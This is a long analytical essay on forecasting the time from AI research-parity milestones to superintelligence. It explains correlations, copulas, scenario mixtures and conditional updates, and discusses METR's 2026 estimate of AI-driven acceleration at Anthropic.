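Governments and companies may respond to A by slowing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 round-up of reactions to new evidence of faster progress, reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters call it incredibly urgent to pause or pace frontier development if SAR is coming in 2027. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, has also called for a pause.

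Some responses have triggers set in advance. Anthropic's is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its internal AI development. These measures would make takeoff safer but not necessarily slower. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

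The prospect of a pause after A could push the correlation in either direction. Early dates go with longer gaps if an early A causes enough alarm to bring about a pause, but late dates go with longer gaps if governments can only act after years of preparation. Forethought expects institutions to be better prepared on longer timelines, which would make the correlation more positive.

Slow political reactions to A can also lengthen gaps that would already be fairly long, without affecting the shortest ones. Suppose a government needs six months after A to pass a law that halves the pace of AI progress. A gap that would have lasted a year then lasts eighteen months, but a gap of four months ends before the law passes. If short gaps mostly follow an early A, this strengthens the positive correlation.

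### Time to train

Training time also limits how short the gap can get, because a better algorithm doesn't improve the AIs doing the research until the company has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Model originally ignored this delay, so its simulated AIs benefited from each software improvement immediately. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added the leading model's training run to the simulation, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

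Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, made a further adjustment for delays no one has thought of yet. In a quarter of Halstead's simulations, the time from AC to TED-AI can't be less than six months. Halstead also randomly limited that time to at most two, five or ten years, or set no limit, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing.

If an early A goes with a short gap, a minimum gap mostly affects futures with an early A, and a maximum gap mostly affects futures with a late A. Both limits narrow the difference in gap length between early and late futures. Without a minimum, extending a strong correlation to ever earlier dates eventually gives impossibly short gaps. For example, a very early A might imply a gap of two months, but if the company has to train two new models in sequence, at three months each, the gap must be at least six months.

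### What people have observed

Nobody has yet observed a gap between AC and ASI, so there is no data from which to calculate a correlation. But people can observe how much AI speeds up research before A. The best evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Their November 2026 report estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues note that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

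Rodriguez reports that METR also ruled out extra compute as the explanation. That fits the view that the software loop is already running, and it makes it more plausible that automation has a large effect both before and after A. But the estimate covers only one company and only tasks with clear measures of success. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A faster approach to A also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating once research taste becomes the bottleneck.

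Comparing forecasters doesn't help much either. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected AC earlier than Lifland did and also expected a shorter wait from AC to ASI, with a median of 1.5 years against Lifland's 2. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026 expected AC sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later. Either difference between forecasters could arise even if both thought A and G were independent.

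Older technologies might offer a better test. To estimate how quickly research taste will improve, the AI Futures Project looked at how fast AI has moved through the range of human performance on other measures. The same histories could show whether AI went from average to expert performance faster in fields where it reached average performance sooner than people had predicted. The result would be evidence about shared causes, though games and image recognition may be poor guides to automated research.

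For now, a modest positive correlation is the most reasonable starting point. Almost any forecast that includes uncertainty about how hard AI progress is will have causes that affect both the first date and the gap, whereas a compute overhang requires a particular kind of delay. The model results don't justify a correlation near 1, because much of the correlation they show comes from assumptions and many early simulations still had slow doublings. Forecasters should give more weight to why A arrives early than to the date itself. A short gap is likely if A arrives early because AIs have become good at research in general, but the gap could easily be longer than expected if companies automated coding and little else.

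## Building a joint forecast of the first date and the gap

A forecaster who believes in a modest positive gap correlation still has to put numbers on it. It is easy to get the sign of the gap correlation wrong by starting from the correlation between the dates of A and B, which is the obvious approach because most people think in dates.

### Why to model A and G

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and the variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself. Since G = B − A,

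cov(A, G) = cov(A, B) − var(A).

Dividing by var(A) turns this into a rule about regression slopes. The slope of B on A is the number of years the expected B moves for each year A moves, along the best-fitting straight line. The slope of G on A is that number minus one. An earlier A therefore shortens the expected gap only if the slope of B on A is greater than 1, meaning that each year gained on parity brings the expected date of TED-AI forward by more than a year.

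The slope equals the correlation between the dates times the ratio of B's standard deviation to A's. Suppose B's standard deviation is 5 years and A's is 4 years.

| Correlation between A and B | Slope of B on A | Gap correlation | Expected gap if A comes 4 years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.875 | −0.14 | half a year longer |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.9 | 1.125 | 0.22 | half a year shorter |

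At a correlation of 0.7, the milestones tend to come early or late together, but the gap still gets longer when A is early. If B's date has a smaller standard deviation than A's, the slope of B's date on A's is below 1 at any correlation, so the gap must be negatively correlated with A's date.

Modelling the two dates directly can also put them in the wrong order. If A and B in this example are jointly normal with means of 5 and 8 years, B comes before A in 20% of simulated futures at a correlation of 0.7, and still in 9% at 0.9. If the forecaster instead models A and G, with a distribution for G that has no negative values, B can never come before A.

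Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, modeled the path to a superhuman coder as a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the one before, so every gap had to be positive. They gave most of the gaps lognormal distributions and simulated them with a positive correlation because they thought the difficulties were probably related.

A lognormal distribution allows very short gaps but not a gap of exactly zero, so it can't account for one system reaching both milestones at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. They assigned that 15% to a gap of zero and used a lognormal for the rest.

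### What two date forecasts settle

Many published forecasts give only separate dates for A and B. These still contain some information about the pair if B can't happen without A. In that case every future in which B has arrived by time t is also one in which A has, so

P(B by t, given A by t) = P(B by t) / P(A by t).

Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and a 26% chance of full automation of AI R&D by then. These figures imply an 87% chance that full automation has arrived by that date if parity has. The difference between them is the 4% chance that the end of 2028 falls inside the gap, after parity but before full automation.

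That 4% limits any joint forecast. Suppose Greenblatt also gave parity a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. At most 4 of those 15 percentage points could cover cases where full automation still hasn't arrived by the end of 2028. The chance of full automation by the end of 2028, given parity by the end of 2027, would then be at least 11/15, or about 73%, whatever the gap correlation.

When the two probabilities are close, a small change in either one can change the result a lot. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt calls the guesses behind the forecast unstable. If the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 were 28% instead of 26%, the chance that it had not arrived by that date, given parity by then, would fall from 13% to 7%.

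The ratio also pools all the futures in which A arrives by t, whether years or a day before t, so it is not a forecast of the gap after parity in, say, mid-2028. Separate forecasts of the two dates usually don't determine that gap either. Suppose A arrives at year 2 or year 4 with equal probability, and B at year 5 or year 8. If the early A is paired with the early B, the gap is 3 years after an early A and 4 years after a late one. If the early A is paired with the late B, the gap is 6 years after an early A and 1 year after a late one. Both cases have the same forecasts for A and B, the same ratio at every t and the same mean gap of 3.5 years. The date forecasts alone therefore can't show whether an early A should lower the expected gap to 3 years or raise it to 6.

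The dates for A and B limit how they can be paired more when their ranges overlap. If the late date for A were year 6, it could not be paired with year 5 for B, so the early dates would have to go together. But real forecasts spread their probability over many dates, and there are usually many ways to pair them without putting B before A. The forecaster has to choose the pairing, and there are four main ways to do it.

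### A common speed

One way is to assume that the same speed of progress applies before and after A:

A = D₁/S and G = D₂/S.

D₁ is the work needed to reach the first milestone, and D₂ is the further work needed to reach the second, both measured in years at normal speed. S is the actual speed as a multiple of normal. To simulate one future, the forecaster draws D₁, D₂ and S independently, then calculates the time to the first milestone, A = D₁/S, and the gap, G = D₂/S. If D₁ is 4 years, D₂ is 2 years and S is 2, then A is 2 years and G is 1 year. If S is 0.5 instead, A is 8 years and G is 4 years.

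Taking logs turns division into subtraction, so ln A = ln D₁ − ln S and ln G = ln D₂ − ln S. Suppose each of the three logarithms on the right is normal with a variance of 0.5, so that one standard deviation is a factor of about 2. Then ln A and ln G each have a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so A and G have log spreads of 1. Because ln A and ln G share only ln S, their covariance is 0.5, and the gap correlation is therefore also 0.5. With medians of 4 years for D₁, 2 years for D₂ and 1 for S, this is the lognormal forecast in the earlier table's row for a correlation of 0.5.

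With this method, the forecaster judges how much of the uncertainty comes from speed, which is more concrete than judging a correlation. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of methods for getting such judgements from experts, describes a similar technique for project schedules. It uses the percentage by which the range of completion times would narrow, on average, if the expert knew the state of a risk factor shared by several tasks. In the example here, knowing S would cut the log spread of A from 1 to 0.71, narrowing its range on a log scale by 29%.

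The forecaster also has to decide which delays belong to S. A temporary loss of chip supplies, as in the Taiwan example, should go into D₁, while slow learning algorithms that hold back every stage should go into S.

The simple version can't produce a negative gap correlation. It also limits how large a positive one can be when A and G have different log spreads. If A has a log spread of 1 and G has one of 0.5, the variance of ln S can be at most 0.25, the entire variance of ln G, so the correlation can't exceed 0.5. Replacing S with a power of S in the formula for G removes both limits. With G = D₂/S², speed has twice as much effect after A as before it on the log scale, as it might if faster research speeds up later research. With G = D₂ × S, slow progress before A shortens the gap, which is a crude way to represent chips accumulating.

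### Joining two distributions with a copula

A forecaster who already has distributions for A and G can join them with a *copula*, which leaves both unchanged, instead of rebuilding them from speeds and amounts of work. A copula is a joint distribution of percentiles. It specifies how often an A near its 10th percentile occurs with a G near its 10th, 50th or any other percentile. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) explains that any joint distribution can be split into the distributions of the individual variables and a copula, a result known as Sklar's theorem.

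The most common choice is the normal copula, which pairs percentiles of the two forecasts as a bivariate normal distribution would. To simulate a future, the forecaster draws two numbers, say −1 and −0.2, from standard normal distributions with the chosen correlation. These are at the 16th and 42nd percentiles. The forecaster then looks up the 16th percentile of the forecast for A and the 42nd percentile of the forecast for G, which in the lognormal example are 1.5 years and 1.6 years. This method works for distributions of any shape, including one with a 15% chance of a zero gap.

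The correlation here is between the underlying normal numbers, and it can differ a lot from the correlation in years. In the lognormal example, a correlation of 0.5 between the normal numbers gives a correlation of 0.38 between A and G in years. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warn that people often assume correlations behave the same way outside the normal distribution as within it. For two lognormals with log spreads of 1, the correlation in years can't fall below −0.37, even if an earlier A always comes with a longer gap, so a forecaster can't choose −0.5. Clemen and Reilly avoid this by using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values. The rank correlation in the lognormal example is 0.48.

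Even a correct correlation doesn't determine how often extreme values occur together. *Tail dependence* describes whether extreme values of one quantity keep occurring with extreme values of the other, however far into the tail we look. The normal copula has none unless the correlation is perfect, so its earliest dates and shortest gaps become nearly unrelated as we look further into the tail. The Clayton copula has tail dependence at the low end, where A is early and G is short. The table compares the two copulas at the same overall strength, where the earlier A of two random futures has a two-thirds chance of also having the shorter gap.

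| Copula | Earliest 10% of A: chance that G is in its shortest 10% | Earliest 1% of A: chance that G is in its shortest 1% | Latest 1% of A: chance that G is in its longest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Normal | 32% | 13% | 13% |
| Clayton | 53% | 50% | 2% |

In the lognormal example, the first column shows the chance of a gap shorter than about seven months if A arrives within 1.1 years. That chance is 32% with one copula and 53% with the other, a large difference for anyone preparing for a fast takeoff. Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, found that the method used to correlate a risk model's inputs can substantially change its results.

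The Clayton copula fits the view that very early dates almost always have one cause, such as a software feedback loop that works unusually well. The reversed Clayton copula fits the view that the link is strongest for very late dates, because one deep obstacle could delay both milestones for decades. The normal copula is reasonable for someone with no view about the extremes, but its figures for very early dates then come from a formula chosen for mathematical convenience.

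A single correlation also can't represent a gap that first lengthens and then shortens as A gets later. Clemen and Reilly say their method doesn't work for such U-shaped relationships unless the analyst first transforms the variables.

### Mixing scenarios

A forecaster with specific scenarios in mind can describe A and G within each scenario and then weight the scenarios by probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that better software alone is enough for a fast takeoff. In that scenario, the median of A is 2.5 years and the median of G is nine months. Otherwise, progress depends on hardware, and the medians are 6 years for A and 4 years for G. Within each scenario, A and G are independent, and each has a log spread of 0.6.

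The correlation between ln A and ln G is 0.47 across the whole forecast but zero within each scenario, so it comes entirely from not knowing which scenario is true. If A is 1.5 years, the probability of the software scenario rises from 40% to 87%, and the expected gap falls from 3.2 years to 1.4. If A is 6 years, the probability falls to 19% and the expected gap rises to 4.1 years.

A mixture can also represent an expected gap that rises and then falls as the first date gets later. Suppose the forecaster moves 15 percentage points of probability from the hardware scenario to one in which everyone waits for a missing idea while chips accumulate. In that scenario, the median of A is 12 years and the median of G is nine months. The expected gap is then 1.3 years if A arrives after 1.5 years, 3.5 if it arrives after 6 and 2.9 if it arrives after 14. The overall correlation drops to 0.22, even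 though the link between the date and the gap is about as strong as before for early dates.

The greatest advantage of a mixture is that the forecaster can change the scenario weights directly on learning why A arrived early.

A mixture also needs many more judgements, and some that look harmless can distort the forecast. For example, suppose the original two scenarios stay the same except that A has a log spread of 0.3 in the software scenario and 0.9 in the hardware scenario. Reaching A at 1.5 years still favours the software scenario, at 61%. But reaching A at ten months makes the hardware scenario about 98% likely, because ten months is almost impossible under the narrow distribution and only unusual under the wide one. The forecaster would conclude that an extremely early parity means a slow takeoff. Anyone who builds a mixture should check the scenario weights for very early and very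 late dates before using it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher using four scenarios for what the coder would still lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack almost nothing, 25% that it would lack skills that need no extra compute to train, 30% that it would lack skills that do, and 30% that a scientific obstacle would remain. They thought the second and third scenarios would take about 2 and 5 years if humans alone did the research. Because they assumed an early superhuman coder, they would also have needed a distribution of A for each scenario to get a joint forecast.

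### Simulating both milestones

The most ambitious approach is to model AI progress itself and derive both dates from the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* does this, and each run of its simulation produces dates for AC, SAR and other milestones. To forecast the gap after an AC in mid-2028, the forecaster keeps the runs in which AC arrived around then and looks at their gaps. If 5% of 10,000 runs fall in that window, 500 gaps remain, which is easily enough to estimate the median gap but not the rarest outcomes.

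With such a model, the forecaster doesn't have to choose a correlation between the first date and the gap. The model also includes effects that a single speed factor leaves out, such as slowing compute growth. But the correlation still depends on the model's parameters, and the modellers say data support only some of these and the rest are guesses.

Forecasters also tend to adjust the results by hand, which can undo the joint forecast. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Lifland also raised the chance of getting from AC to ASI within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. These adjustments change A and G separately, so they don't specify which gaps now go with which dates.

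One repair is to keep each run's percentiles and look them up in the adjusted distributions. A run with AC at the model's 20th percentile and a gap at its 30th would get the 20th percentile of Lifland's own forecast for AC and the 30th percentile of the adjusted gap. This uses the simulation as a copula. It is a good default when the reasons for the adjustments are unrelated to the date, but Lifland's reasons are partly related to it. The larger change, to gaps under three years, accounted for automation in chip-making and the wider economy, which would mostly speed up takeoffs that are slow in the model. If those takeoffs mostly follow a late AC, the adjustment should shorten gaps that follow a late AC more than those that follow an early one, and so weaken the correlation.

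Most forecasters can start with a speed factor or a normal copula, because the correlation is so uncertain that extra detail adds little. A mixture is worth the extra work when the forecaster expects to learn why A arrived, and a simulation is worth it when the aim is to test the causes.

### Asking forecasters how the gap depends on the date

All these methods except simulation need someone to judge how A and G are related. A practical way is to ask that person for three separate estimates of the median gap, one each for an early, a middling and a late A.

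Suppose the forecaster's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for A are 1.1, 4 and 14.4 years, and the answers are gaps of 1, 2 and 3 years. From the early case to the late one, the logarithm of the gap rises by 1.10 (a factor of 3) while the logarithm of A rises by 2.56 (a factor of 13). Dividing gives a slope of 0.43. For a lognormal forecast,

gap correlation = slope × (log spread of A) / (log spread of G).

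If both log spreads are 1, the correlation is 0.43.

The answer for the middling date helps check whether a single correlation is enough. The slope is 0.54 between the early and middling dates and 0.32 between the middling and late ones, so this forecaster thinks the date matters more when A is early, and a mixture might fit better than a normal copula. The formula can also expose contradictory answers. If the forecaster had given G a log spread of only 0.4, the correlation would come out at 1.07, which is impossible, since a spread that small can't contain the differences in the gap that the forecaster expects between early and late dates.

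Clemen and Reilly describe a version that uses percentiles. In their example, an expert is told that a man's height is at the 70th percentile and estimates the percentile of his weight. If the expert expects the 60th, the rank correlation is 0.5, because the 60th percentile is half as far from the 50th as the 70th is. For AI, the expert would estimate the percentile of the gap if A came at its 10th percentile, and an answer of the 30th would correspond to a rank correlation of 0.5.

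A simpler question is how likely the gap is to be shorter than its median if A arrives before its median date. Under a normal copula, an answer of two-thirds corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Clemen and Reilly also discuss asking experts to compare two random draws, such as two men from the same population. They think this method suits one-off events less well, and each AI milestone will be reached for the first time only once.

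In 1997 they tested three kinds of question on 58 business students, who judged how closely the monthly returns of several investments moved together. The table gives the students' average answers, converted to correlations.

| Pair | Actual correlation | Asked for the correlation | Asked to compare two draws | Asked for a percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
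| Chrysler and car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The students put the pairs in the right order with every method, but they underestimated the strong correlations. A typical student was further off than these averages suggest, because high and low guesses partly cancelled out. The average error was about 0.25 for each method.

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods for assessing dependence in two experiments. Asking people directly for the correlation was the most accurate method and the one they found easiest. Experience with the variables and training in the method helped somewhat. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Methods*, found that averaging across experts and across methods improves accuracy, though each added expert or method helps less than the one before.

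Werner and colleagues report conflicting results from other studies, so this may not be a good argument against asking about early and late dates. In one study, 14 experts judged how air pollutants were related. The three most accurate experts had given correlations directly, yet on average the experts did better when asked for conditional probabilities. Another study compared five techniques on pairs such as height and weight. The best was to ask how the expected value of one quantity would change if the other were higher, and then to ask for a range given an exact value of the other. That is very close to asking for the gap after a given A. Asking people how much their uncertainty would shrink produced inaccurate and sometimes contradictory answers.

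None of these experiments involved anything like AI milestones. The students had some experience of how share prices move together, but nobody has experience of gaps between parity and TED-AI. Asking directly for "the correlation" also risks a forecaster answering with the correlation between A and B rather than between A and the gap. It makes sense to ask both ways and discuss any large difference.

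An error of 0.25 in the correlation matters more for some forecasts than for others. Clemen and Reilly changed the correlations in a model of a small airline by that amount in every combination, and in half the cases the expected profit stayed within 7% of the original. The gap after an early A is more sensitive. In the lognormal example, if A arrives at 1.1 years, the median gap is 1.5 years at a correlation of 0.25, 1.05 at 0.5 and 0.8 at 0.75. But even if the correlation were known to be exactly 0.5, the gap would have an 80% chance of falling between 0.35 and 3.2 years. So the correlation affects the best guess, but uncertainty about it accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty about the gap.

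### Estimating from earlier milestones

One could check these judgements against the history of AI in fields such as board games and image recognition. In each field, A would be the time from the start of serious work to average human performance, and G the further time taken to match the best humans.

Some of the gaps are still open, and leaving those fields out biases the estimated correlation. Suppose A is either 2 or 8 years, G is either 1 or 4 years, and all four combinations are equally common, so the true correlation is zero. If every field started ten years ago, fields with an A of 8 and a G of 4 are still open because they need twelve years. Among the rest, the average gap is 2.5 years after an early A and 1 year after a late one, and the correlation is −0.5.

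Medical statisticians face the same problem with successive stages of a disease. Van Keilegom, de Uña-Álvarez and Meira-Machado (2010), in *Nonparametric Location-Scale Models for Censored Successive Survival Times*, give the example of the times from HIV infection to AIDS and from AIDS to death. A study that ends on a fixed date has less time to observe the second stage in patients whose first stage was long. If those patients also tend to have long second stages, the study is most likely to miss the pairs that would reveal the correlation.

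The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to handle unfinished waits. It uses the fact that each has lasted at least as long as it has been observed. It works for A and for B if the length of follow-up is unrelated to both. It generally fails for G, because the time left to observe G depends on A, which may be related to G. *Nonparametric estimation of the gap time distributions for serial events* (Lin, Sun and Ying, 1999) provides an estimator for the joint distribution of successive gaps that allows for this, and applies it to a study of colon cancer.

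The basic correction gives more weight to completed pairs that had a smaller chance of being complete by now. If half the fields in the example had started fifteen years ago instead of ten, half of the twelve-year histories would be complete, so each completed one should count twice. Weighting cannot correct for histories longer than the oldest field has existed.

Van Keilegom and colleagues go further by assuming that the distribution of the second gap has the same shape after every first gap, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Early cases, which are mostly complete, can then be used to estimate the long gaps missing from late ones. A lognormal forecast of A and G satisfies this assumption on the log scale. If the assumption holds, the method can do much better than other methods when many gaps are still open. If gaps after very late first dates follow a different pattern, the method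 will estimate them wrongly.

The requirement that follow-up be unrelated to difficulty is doubtful for AI, because researchers probably took up the more tractable games first, so the fields with the longest histories may also be the easy ones. There may also be too few fields. Van Keilegom and colleagues tested their method on simulated samples of 100 and 150, and it would be hard to find that many independent pairs of AI milestones. With twenty complete pairs and no true correlation, the estimated correlation would typically be off by about 0.2, which is not much better than the students did.

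## Updating the gap when the first milestone arrives, is late or comes into view

A forecaster can calculate the conditional gap from a joint forecast, but the result depends on exactly what they have learned about A. In the lognormal example with a gap correlation of 0.5, the typical gap is 1.4 years if parity arrives at year 2, 1.1 years if it arrives at some point in the first two years, and 2.5 years if two years pass without it. People often use the figure for one of these cases to answer a question about another.

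### When A arrives on a known date

If the logarithms of A and G are jointly normal, the expected logarithm of G moves along a straight line as the logarithm of A changes. Converting back from logarithms turns the line into a power:

median of G given A = a is median(G) × (a / median(A))^slope,

where slope = gap correlation × (log spread of G) / (log spread of A).

A forecaster's estimates of the gap after an early, a middling and a late A give this same slope. At a slope of 1, halving A halves the median gap. At 0.5, halving A multiplies the median gap by 0.71, and at zero, changing A does not change the median gap.

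In the lognormal example, A has a median of 4 years, G has a median of 2, and both log spreads are 1, so the slope equals the correlation. If the correlation is 0.5 and A arrives at year 2, half its median, the median gap becomes 2 × 0.5^0.5, or 1.4 years. Subtracting the first milestone's median date from the second's would have given 2.6 years. About half of the 1.2-year difference comes from using the true median gap of 2.0 years, and the other half comes from A's early arrival.

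If parity (A) arrives at year 2, two years before its median date, the median date for B moves from year 6.6 to year 3.4, which leaves a median wait of 1.4 years. A reader who keeps the original median for B would expect a wait of 4.6 years, which is much too long.

The mean gap is longer than the median because some uncertainty about G remains. Knowing A reduces the log spread of G by a factor of √(1 − correlation²), so

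mean of G given A = a is (median of G given A = a) × e^(½ × (log spread of G)² × (1 − correlation²)).

The table applies both formulas to an A of 2 years.

| Gap correlation | Difference of medians before A arrives (years) | Median gap after A at year 2 | Mean gap after A at year 2 | 80% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 0.9 to 8.6 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.6 to 7.2 |
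| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 to 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.9 |

The difference of medians overestimates the gap in every row, even at a correlation of −0.5, where an early A lengthens the gap. The rows differ much more at the top of the range than at the bottom. A gap of about half a year is possible at any correlation from 0 to 0.9, but a gap of four years is plausible at 0.5 and almost impossible at 0.9. A forecaster who overstates the correlation will therefore mostly be too confident that the gap can't be long.

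The formula also applies when A is late. If A arrives at year 8, twice its median, and the correlation is 0.5, the median gap is 2.8 years.

People may also disagree about when parity (A) happened, since nobody will fire all the researchers to test for it. Suppose some observers date it to year 2 and others to year 3. Their median gaps are 1.4 and 1.7 years, so they expect the second milestone (B) at years 3.4 and 4.7, a difference of 1.3 years compared with one year for A.

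The forecast of the gap also needs updating after A arrives, while B has yet to arrive. If A arrived at year 2 and a year then passes without B, the gap can no longer be shorter than a year, and its median rises from 1.4 years to 2.1. The median remaining wait is then 1.1 years, only about four months less than when A arrived.

### When A arrives before a cutoff, or has not arrived yet

Many published estimates of the gap are conditional only on A arriving before some date. Greenblatt's median gap of 1.75 years is conditional on parity before 2035, so it combines cases where parity arrives in 2027 with cases where it arrives in 2034. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast is instead conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. Comparing the two kinds of forecast requires converting one into the other.

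For a cutoff of c years, first measure how far the cutoff is from A's median in log spreads:

z = (ln c − ln median(A)) / (log spread of A).

Let φ(z) be the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) the probability below it. Learning that A arrived before the cutoff changes the mean of ln G by

−correlation × (log spread of G) × φ(z) / Φ(z).

Learning that A has not arrived by the cutoff changes it by

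+correlation × (log spread of G) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)).

If the cutoff is A's median, z is zero, φ(z) is 0.399 and Φ(z) is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the shift is 0.399 in either direction, which is a factor of 1.49. The typical gap is about 1.3 years if A comes before its median date and 3.0 years if it comes after. "Typical" here means the *geometric mean*, found by averaging the logarithms and converting back. It equals the median for a lognormal distribution and is very close to the median in these cases.

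| Date | Typical gap if A arrives exactly then | If A arrives before then | If A has not arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Year 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Year 8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The last column explains why the expected gap can rise while parity is late and then fall when it arrives, even if the forecaster's beliefs about how A and G are related haven't changed. A forecaster who sees two years pass without parity should expect a gap of about 2.5 years, up from 2.0 at the start. If parity arrives the next day, the same forecaster should expect 1.4. Each day without parity rules out one more early date and lengthens the expected gap a little, whereas parity's arrival rules out all later dates at once. Weighted by their probabilities, the many small rises and the one possible large fall cancel out in the mean of ln G.

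If the gap correlation is positive, a gap published while parity is still in the future is too long to use on the day parity arrives. The error can be large even when parity arrives on its original median date. In the example, the typical gap falls from 3.0 years to 2.0 if parity arrives at year 4.

### When the condition is about B

Sometimes the assumption is about the later milestone, as in "if TED-AI arrives by 2030, how long will the gap be?" B can arrive by the deadline only if A is early enough and G is short enough, so this condition selects for both early first dates and short gaps, even if A and G are unrelated.

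In the independent version of the two-world forecast, A is 2 or 8 years, G is half a year or 4 years, and all four combinations are equally likely. If B arrives within nine years, only the combination of an 8-year A and a 4-year G is ruled out, and the mean gap falls from 2.25 years to 1.67. Among the remaining futures, the mean gap is 2.25 years after an early A and half a year after a late one, so A and G are now negatively correlated. This correlation arises because a late A leaves no time for a long gap before the nine-year deadline, not because of anything about AI progress.

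In the lognormal example at a correlation of 0.5, B has a 28% chance of arriving within 4 years. In those futures, A typically arrives at year 1.3 and the gap is typically 0.8 years. Someone who learned only that A had arrived at year 1.3 would expect a gap of about 1.15 years. The further reduction from 1.15 to 0.8 years comes from counting only futures in which B arrives within 4 years, since those tend to have short gaps.

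In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. If it does, the gap between SAR and TED-AI must be shorter than about fourteen months, because both would have to arrive between the forecast and the end of 2027. The short gaps in scenarios built around such a deadline are therefore not evidence that SAR generally leads quickly to TED-AI.

### Evidence about speed before A arrives

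Forecasters can learn something about G before A arrives. In the common-speed model, the same speed of progress, S, applies before and after A. If researchers could measure S directly and found that it was 2, or twice the normal speed, the median of A would fall from 4 years to 2 and the median gap from 2 years to 1.

That gap is shorter than the 1.4 years we would forecast after seeing A arrive at year 2. A might arrive early because speed is high or because there was less work to do than expected, and we can tell which by measuring speed directly.

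It also means that A's date gives no information about the gap. If S is known to be 2 and A arrives at year 4 instead of year 2, the first stretch needed more work, and the median gap is still 1 year. A forecaster who has already shortened their estimate of the gap because progress looks fast should therefore not shorten it by the full amount again when A arrives early.

The AI Futures Project has tried to measure speed by comparing real progress with the AI 2027 scenario, in which takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence happens during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, they wrote, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They divided both the time until takeoff and the gap by the same speed, so takeoff starts later and the gap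 is about one and a half times as long. They also expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would lengthen both periods before accounting for any effect of AI on research.

By July 2026, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%, which would cut the stretched takeoff from about eighteen months to sixteen.

Evidence moves a forecast only if the forecaster didn't already expect it. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely a threefold acceleration was under various conditions. If AIs did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Both groups thought that AIs beating humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, would be weak evidence, because many already expected it by 2027.

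It helps to decide in advance what would count as a surprise. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* did this for a claim about Anthropic's Mythos model. The post's best guess was that AI actually made research staff work about 1.55 times as fast, and it called measures of this kind some of the most relevant for judging how close the main milestones are.

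### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The largest surprise so far came in November 2026, when METR published the results of its eleven weeks at Anthropic. The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall estimate of about 2 also took other evidence into account.

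The result depends on which models are in the data. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

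The comparison could also overstate the change if progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also thought the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, and that METR's team had some disagreements.

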